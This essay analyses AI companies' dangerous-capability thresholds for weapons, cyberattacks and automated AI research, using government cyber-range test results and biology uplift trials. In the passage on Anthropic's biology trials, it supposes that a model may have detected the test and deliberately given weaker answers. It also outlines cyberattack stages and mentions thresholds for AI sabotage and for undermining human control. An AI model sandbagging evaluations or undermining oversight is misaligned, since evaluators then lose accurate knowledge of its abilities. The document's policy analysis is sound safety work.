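The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI and DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic doesn't. The companies rewrite these documents often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company still listed it as current on December 2, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, and in August the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further.

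OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating them | Gives poorly or moderately resourced actors uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |
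| New kinds of weapon | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed | Critical: helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the engineering work without people | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
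| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's research staff, or AI progress reaches "double the rate" | High: equals a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google", or progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

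### What the thresholds measure

Most of the weapons thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for new kinds of weapon, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares with having no generative AI at all.

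Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each new model with the last one on the market, find a small improvement every time, and never cross the threshold, however much help the models gave in total. DeepMind's fixed baseline only partly prevents this, because the company may consider whether a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected when it decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

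Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon is the most carefully specified of the uplift thresholds. To meet it, a model must let a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A test designer would know whom to recruit and what to ask of them, but not how often they would have to succeed.

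OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack depends on what the model can do by itself. This is easier to test because it requires no volunteers, and a harmless copy of a real system is a fair substitute for the target. The wording leaves room for argument about how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Even so, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had met this threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Loose wording doesn't prevent a trigger from firing when the evidence is strong and the company is willing to act on it, but it causes more trouble in close cases.

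DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattack depend on expected harm. A simple version of the calculation would be:

added harm per year = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon, the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and a success kills 10,000 people. The added harm is 10 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. If only one person tries, the same model adds 200. Capability tests can inform only the middle term, the increase in the chance of success. Someone still has to estimate how many people would try and how many an attack would kill.

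This makes DeepMind's trigger similar to the modelled-loss trigger of a catastrophe bond. It is based on estimates of the harm itself, so it should have less basis risk than a test score if the estimates are good. But the parties to a bond choose the model before they sign, while DeepMind will make its own estimates when it assesses whether the trigger has been met.

OpenAI puts figures on harm, but they seem to have little influence on where it sets its thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, uses figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The damage figure is at least a hundred times smaller, yet both documents describe the dangerous level of help for novice weapon-makers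 in almost the same words. That threshold therefore can't be closely tied to either amount of harm.

All three companies have a threshold for AI research based on the pace of progress. OpenAI's requires an improvement like the one between its models o1 and o3 to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires the pace to double, and DeepMind's requires a "substantial" acceleration. If AI tools tripled the pace, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would not have crossed this one. An outsider could not tell whether DeepMind had crossed its threshold.

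Anthropic's version also has several conditions that must all hold, which makes the trigger harder to meet, as with the pandemic bonds. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the change. And the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. However, "plausible" is a low standard of proof, and Anthropic can act on what it expects as well as on what it observes, both of which make the trigger easier to meet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected.

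Two thresholds fit none of these types. Anthropic has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It depends partly on how people use a model, so a company could cross it just by giving an existing model more access. DeepMind has one for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It applies whenever the evidence of safety is too weak, while most thresholds require evidence of danger.

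### Which parts the companies fixed

The table below applies the five parts of a trigger to the thresholds for helping novices make known weapons.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Fixed in words: help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Fixed in words: help beyond the tools of 2021 | Fixed in words: expected harm beyond a world without generative AI |
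| Source of the measurement | Open: no "highly specific advance detail" on tests | Partly fixed: tests of biological ability also stand for chemical ability | Partly fixed: "early warning evaluations", along with expert opinion and other information |
| Line | Open: "significantly" | Open: "meaningful" | Open: "severe scale" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" in the company |
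| Consequence | Keep or improve current protections, including filters that block dangerous requests | Safeguards and security that meet OpenAI's "High standard" | Safeguards that bring the risk "to an acceptable level", and a recommended level of security |

None of the three companies gives a number for how much help with making weapons would cross its threshold. Karnofsky's suggestion of a chance above 10 percent is more exact than the similar company thresholds. The companies give numbers only in their thresholds for AI research, probably because a company can observe its own research speeding up but not novices making weapons.

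OpenAI uses biological tests for the whole chemical and biological category, which is a small, clear source of basis risk. The company reasons, sensibly, that biological weapons could do more damage than chemical ones. But a model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology could be dangerous without coming near the threshold.

The lack of a fixed test matters even more. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. But it says some tests can rule out a dangerous ability and can't establish that a model has it, so the decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind also says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Under either policy, it is hard to name a test result that would oblige the company to declare a threshold crossed. By contrast, the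 calculation agent for Jamaica's bond has no discretion over whether the trigger has been met once it has the storm's track and pressure.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained more testing rules that an outsider could have checked. It required tests every three months and gave a figure of 1 percent of compute for elicitation. It also called for a sixfold buffer between the current model and the dangerous level, and named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

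Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed most of these details. The company now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests named in advance. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It dropped the 1 percent figure because specific methods go out of date, and the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of tests to six months, because testing more often had left teams less time to test well.

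The company also downgraded one threshold to a "checkpoint". The original policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Under version 2.0, reaching that point would only prompt further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not call for the stricter safeguards. In insurance terms, it removed a false trigger before the trigger was met.

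Anthropic sought more flexibility partly because of its own compliance record. Its updates page lists four shortfalls from the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although the policy's ambiguous text could be read as requiring an update. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

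The buffer supports its conclusion, because the company had promised a margin that nobody knew how to measure. The late tests are evidence against it. Anthropic could find and admit a trivial three-day delay only because the policy gave a number. If a company has to make an "affirmative case" that its model is safe, an outsider who thinks the case is weak disagrees with the company but doesn't have evidence of a breach.

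The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to keep stable. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically faster progress. By February 2026 the company was struggling to rule out the lower level. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said such decisions required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

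Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite, which described the danger as AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. These are very different conditions, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. In April, version 3.1 defined the condition as doubling the pace of progress.

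In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. People had asked whether it would be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic decided this would not count, because it intends the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

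The reasoning is coherent, but the July revision also made the trigger harder to meet. Anthropic, which would bear the consequences if the trigger were met, made the change alone, whereas a reset in a catastrophe bond follows an agreed rule. Anyone can still see the changes, because Anthropic logs them and publishes marked-up comparisons with most new versions.

Version 3.3, in May 2026, similarly rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapon to "better track the threat model of concern". An earlier version described the danger as help for moderately resourced state programs, while the current one describes it as the loss of a bottleneck in expertise. The change probably reduces basis risk, because a shortage of expertise can protect the public from any well-funded group, state-backed or not.

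Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, and the company gives no reason in its changelog. The company does say that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and that other policies cover other dangers. Oddly, this means the ability that led OpenAI to declare its first Critical model would not, by itself, cross any threshold at Anthropic.

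### Words or numbers?

The companies argue for qualitative wording mainly because their tests quickly become useless. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy next year, and a score that seemed alarming when the company wrote its policy may turn out to mean little. If the policy names the test, the company must either follow a rule it no longer believes in or amend the policy. A number can also give a false impression of knowledge, as Anthropic's sixfold buffer did.

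Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the consequences of a trigger. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls each level would require. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the new version to upset people who had seen the policy as a way of "binding ourselves to the mast", but he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

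Critics reply that a promise this flexible doesn't commit a company to much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of OpenAI's 2025 framework, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and complains that it contains almost nothing about the tests. The reviewer was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattack, and had to read the reports OpenAI publishes with each model to learn how the testing is done. The reviewer called those tests "a mixed bag". Readers can therefore learn how OpenAI decided about a past model, but they have much less information for predicting its decision about the next one.

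Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It writes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. A vague commitment binds a company very little if the company also decides what it means, but qualitative wording would be much less of a problem if outside bodies decided. Courts apply words such as "reasonable" every day, and this works tolerably well because the judge is not a party to the case.

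The number of levels is also disputed. OpenAI's first framework had four, and the 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that each remaining level corresponds to specific commitments. A critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that the two lower levels triggered no action, but argues that they helped people think about how capable different models were and see when a model was getting closer to danger.

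DeepMind, by contrast, added tracked capability levels in April 2026, which call for a proportionate response to significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. For weapons, the tracked level covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". This works a little like a sliding payout, since a small error in the assessment now matters less. But the benefit is limited while "significant" and "severe" have no figures attached, because the company must now judge two vague thresholds instead of one.

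A company can also use a fixed test score as an early warning, backed by a qualitative threshold. DeepMind comes close to this with its "alert thresholds", which may use test results and expert opinion to flag that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, the company must examine it more closely. An outdated test would therefore cause some extra work but not delay a product, which answers much of the companies' objection to numerical thresholds.

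But DeepMind's framework also covers the case where the company investigates further and decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. Its response may then include "updating the alert threshold". Sometimes that will be right, because the old threshold was too low. However, a company that raises the threshold after its own model has reached it knows that the change will favor the company, while the parties to a bond's reset rule don't know whom a reset will favor.

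## How closely do capability tests track the danger they stand for?

Nobody can estimate the basis risk of a capability test the way modellers can for a hurricane bond, because there is no long record of attacks carried out with AI. Researchers can instead work out the steps by which an ability would lead to harm and check how many of them a test covers.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, looked for minimum thresholds that every company could share and outsiders could check. They found a candidate for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

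### From an ability to a harm

Like the calculation behind Google DeepMind's weapons threshold, theirs multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They apply it to ten kinds of cybercrime. One is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. The calculation assumes 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 percent succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each:

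80,000,000 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion a year

AI can raise any of the three numbers. Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 16 million phishing attempts a year, and that 12 percent of these would succeed. At $10,000 of harm per successful attempt, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. For all ten kinds of crime together, they estimate $500 billion of harm a year without AI and $67.9 billion of added harm.

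A capability test mainly helps to estimate the chance of success, and a test of one skill doesn't help much even with that. Most serious attacks take several steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them. For an attack that takes over a company's network, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Chance of success, if the earlier steps worked |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.60 |
| Running malicious code | 0.50 |
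| Gaining an administrator's powers | 0.70 |
| Spreading to other machines | 0.65 |
| Collecting the data | 0.90 |
| Getting the data out | 0.85 |
| Doing damage or collecting money | 0.80 |
| All seven | 0.084 |

The attacker has at least an even chance at each of the seven steps but only an 8.4 percent chance of completing them all. If an AI model made the hardest step, running the code, certain to work, the overall chance would rise to 16.7 percent, because the attacker could still fail at any of the other six. A model with a perfect score on a test of one of these skills would therefore at most double the attacker's chance of success.

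Alternative routes have the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by phishing, with a 40 percent chance of success, or through a flaw in its software, with a 30 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.60 × 0.70) = 0.58, or 58 percent

A test that gives the model only one way in will therefore understate what an attacker with several options could do.

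### A test of a whole cyberattack

The obvious remedy is to test the whole chain at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to do this. It has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

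| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 |

AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. Its score of 6 comes from a newer version of the model, which AISI tested a few weeks later. Anterola and colleagues compare that 6 with GPT-5.5's earlier 2, which makes the gap between the models look wider than it was in either round of tests. With only ten attempts, chance could also account for much of the gap.

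They propose that a company apply stricter safeguards once its model can complete the whole attack in this test at all. They prefer this to a threshold of, say, 5 percent because no model released before 2026 had finished, and because people will argue less about whether a model has finished than about whether 5 percent is the right number. To guard against a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition, so the rule has no effect.

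The test covers the chain well, but the network is an easy target. According to AISI, it has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Anterola and colleagues put the chance of a successful network attack at 60 percent, because Mythos Preview completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts. The seven steps in the table above give 8.4 percent for the same chance. The paper reports this sevenfold difference but doesn't explain it. The missing defenders may be part of the reason. Another part may be that most of the step-by-step figures came from a study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, where different steps are hard.

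The test also leaves out most of the expected harm. Only two of the ten kinds of crime in the calculation depend on the test result, and they account for $18 billion of the $67.9 billion in expected annual harm. With everything else unchanged, a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and common malware.

### What the two companies did in April 2026

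GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came out about two weeks apart, and both could complete the attack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High under its *Preparedness Framework*, added safeguards and started a program to give trusted users wider access. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattack, so nothing in it applied to Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues use the contrast to argue for a shared threshold, which both models would have crossed.

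Yet Anthropic, the company without a trigger, arguably took the stronger precaution. It called Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that it also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had overreacted, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests.

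This weakens the paper's example, since the missing threshold didn't lead to a careless release. The example is still a fair argument for having a threshold, because Anthropic chose its own precautions and could have dropped them without breaking a promise. In June it released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better on cyber tests, and outsiders had no threshold to judge that decision by.

### When a test stops telling models apart

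A test result also depends on how long the testers let the model work. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. On AISI's network, raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, and results were still improving at the highest limit. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed at 300 million.

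Anterola and colleagues therefore want the threshold to specify 100 million tokens and a fixed test setup. This makes results comparable, but attackers don't have to stop at the same limit. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in a later and harder test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens at a cost of $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens cost about $230, which is very little to a criminal hoping for a ransom in the millions. As prices fall, a fixed limit covers a shrinking share of what an attacker can afford. One remedy, suggested by the scheduled resets in catastrophe bonds, would be to define the limit in dollars and update the number of tokens every few months.

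AISI has also had the opposite problem of a test becoming too easy. Besides the simulated networks, it keeps a collection of narrower hacking tasks and compares models by the length of task they can do reliably. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed each of the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the measure, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can still compare models, and accepts that the scores understate what the models can do.

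Researchers call a test saturated when models score at or near its maximum. A barometer that can't read below 950 millibars has a similar limit, since it would show the same pressure for a moderate hurricane and a catastrophic one. A saturated test can still trigger a commitment, but it will do so for every new model, even one no more dangerous than the last. It also can't show when a model reaches a higher threshold.

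The proposed threshold for completing the whole attack became much less informative within eight months. AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. A US security company helped design it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the plan. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models got through the network in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

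Even Zero Energy is easier than a well-run company network. Zorz lists AISI's caveats: no security team was watching, an important Windows protection was off, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result shows that these models can find their own way into a network whose designers tried to keep them out, but not that they could defeat a strong security team.

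Another set of tests shows a smaller jump between the same two generations. The AI security firm Irregular had models attack real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, elite. On AISI's network, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent between the same two models. A trigger based on Zero Energy would have given no warning before GPT-6 Astra, while Irregular's tests would have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of the skills. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level, but a company that required a model to solve an elite challenge first would not have done so.

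### Have the attacks followed?

Models first completed AISI's simulated attack in April 2026. By late September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Someone who judged the April triggers on that evidence might have called them false alarms.

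By November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

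A plausible explanation for the delay is that open models take time to catch up with the best closed ones in hacking ability. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so open models would match April's best closed models between August and November. The timing could be a coincidence, and better hacking tools probably contributed as well.

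Even so, this is the best available evidence on how cyber triggers relate to harm, and it suggests that missed triggers are the bigger problem. The thresholds mostly cover sophisticated attacks by the most capable models, but the recent increase came from a larger number of ordinary attacks, often using cheaper models. A company that releases a cheaper model may have no threshold that the model could cross. Misses are also more likely when tests limit tokens or cover only one version of a model. False triggers are a greater risk for thresholds about well-defended targets, such as OpenAI's Critical level, because testing on a simulated network without a security team makes attacks look easier than they are.

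### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. An AI model can help most with planning, which depends largely on information. The middle stages require physical materials and practical skills that people usually learn in a laboratory.

Existing tests concentrate on information. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, experts score about 22 percent and the best models about 52 percent. GPT-4o scored about 30 percent in 2024, so a trigger set at expert performance would have fired two years ago. But such tests mostly cover only some of the steps needed to cause harm. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of producing a good plan and a 1 percent chance of carrying it out. Even perfect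 advice on planning would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.5 to 1 percent.

That is less reassuring than it seems, because there are several ways to acquire or deliver an agent, and blocking one leaves the others. AI is also starting to help with practical work. Some systems design experiments, and others guide people at the laboratory bench using smart glasses and robots. Nobody has a test of whether AI helps with delivery, so a trigger based on the current tests could easily miss a change there.

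#### Trials that compare people with and without AI

Uplift trials measure something closer to the danger itself. In a 2024 trial by the US research institute RAND, some teams planned biological attacks using only the internet, while others also used an AI model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The models RAND tested are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the current danger.

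Anthropic's later trials gave higher figures. Participants wrote laboratory plans, which experts scored. In May 2025, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as plans written without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. But Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor and found that it made more critical errors.

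These results don't establish that the danger nearly crossed a line and then receded. The samples were small and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for the results, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. The later model could also have detected the test and given weaker answers than it was capable of. And even if a plan's score doubles, the chance that someone can carry it out may not.

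*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that tested practical work directly. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, they worked through the tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with some safety filters off, and the other half had only the ordinary internet. Neither group received instructions, and both had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial is close to the harmless substitute experiment that Karnofsky called slow and expensive.

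Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and its members generally got further before they failed. However, the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction in success, no effect, and an increase well above Anthropic's threshold of 2. So their trial of 153 people was too small to show whether a threshold like that had been crossed. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6 percent success rate. It would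 also take months, during which companies would release newer models. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after their participants finished.

Trials run on a computer are faster. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one with 57 novices, who answered questions or completed programming and analysis tasks. Such a trial can test whether AI helps people with the information they need, but not whether they could do the physical work.

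#### What a defensible threshold would need

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biology test that could do what AISI's network does for cyberattacks. It would have to cover the whole chain, leave room for better models to score higher, and have results that independent testers had confirmed. None of the tests they examined met all three requirements. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole chain, but other organizations can't repeat them.

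More fundamentally, there is almost no data to check an estimate of biological risk against. The number of attempts at a sophisticated biological attack is close to zero, nobody has observed how often an attempt completes the full chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Cybercrime, by contrast, happens constantly, so a bad guess about phishing will eventually conflict with the data.

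Under one proposed threshold, experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, with a range of uncertainty, and a simulation would combine their estimates many thousands of times. The trigger would be met if the chance of a successful attack rose by more than some factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. Most of that rise would have to come from acquiring, preparing and delivering the agent used in the attack, because these stages now hold attackers back. The experts have not yet made those estimates in a form that the companies could share. Even if they did, the trigger would measure expert opinion about attacks that have never happened.

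For helping novices make known weapons, false triggers seem more likely than missed ones at present. Models have beaten experts on written tests for years, while the best laboratory trial found no large benefit. A threshold's wording can also produce false triggers. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, on a very literal reading of its threshold for new kinds of weapon, "many models already" gave significant help, and a month later it rewrote the threshold. The balance could change quickly if AI gets better at practical laboratory work, which the usual tests barely measure. Nor is the current balance a reason for companies to ignore their triggers, because an unnecessary filter on biology questions does much less harm than an epidemic.

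### The same model under different conditions of release

The danger from a model also depends on who can use it. To account for this, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm for each kind of attacker by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for public access through a company's own service. The table shows their results for cybercrime with a model at the level of Mythos Preview.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
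|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download its weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The model has the same capability in every row, but the estimated harm differs more than 400-fold between downloadable weights and vetted access. The factor for vetted users varies because a company can usually screen out an unskilled criminal, while a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business. Companies can also apply different rules to different users of the same service. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

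Most AI capability thresholds have no equivalent of the resets that adjust a catastrophe bond when its sponsor insures more property. If someone steals a model's weights or gets around its safeguards after the company has tested it, the danger increases but the test score stays the same. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the safeguards disabled, so the results are a good guide to what a thief could do with the model but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

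This suggests a second condition for a cyber trigger. Once a model can complete a whole attack, the company would have to show that its safeguards keep exposure below a stated level. Anterola and colleagues calculate such a level from a benchmark of $1 billion in added harm a year:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.015

The safeguards would have to reduce exposure to 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access. To check this, an auditor would need to know how often the vetting process accepts impostors, how often users defeat the filters, and how well the company protects the weights. Companies don't publish most of this, so at present nobody can verify whether the safeguards meet that target.

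### Which conclusions survive without the assumed numbers?

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the dollar figures in their paper rest on assumptions. The $500 billion total for cybercrime comes from another study, which gave a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that total among the ten kinds of crime and adjusted the figures until they added up, so the 80 million phishing attempts are an illustration rather than a count. They also guessed the exposure factors and the number of extra attempts due to AI. They left out the ways AI helps defenders, which probably matter most for phishing and common malware.

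They are confident that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, whichever estimate of total cybercrime is right. The lowest estimate gives $13.6 billion, so the other assumptions would together have to overstate the harm almost 14 times to bring it below $1 billion. But this conclusion is not much use for setting a threshold. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that can't complete a single simulated attack, so the $1 billion benchmark would also count far weaker models as too dangerous. The benchmark also comes from a Californian law about damage in a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

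The proposed cyber threshold is based on an observed change, from models that never completed the simulated attack to models that sometimes did, so it doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. Release conditions also matter whatever the figures are, because fewer attackers with access must mean less harm, although nobody knows whether vetting users reduces the danger by a factor of 200 or of 5. The conclusion about biology relies on no assumed numbers, only on the lack of a test that covers the whole chain.

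## Would training compute or the pace of progress make a better trigger?

Capability tests go out of date within months, and no biology test covers the whole chain from a model's ability to a harm. Lawmakers and some AI researchers have therefore looked for quantities more like air pressure, which anyone with the right instrument can measure. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the speed at which models improve, and how well a model predicts text.

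### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, usually by multiplying six operations by the number of weights and by the number of tokens of training text. For a model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This model would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing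 a systemic risk if it is just as capable.

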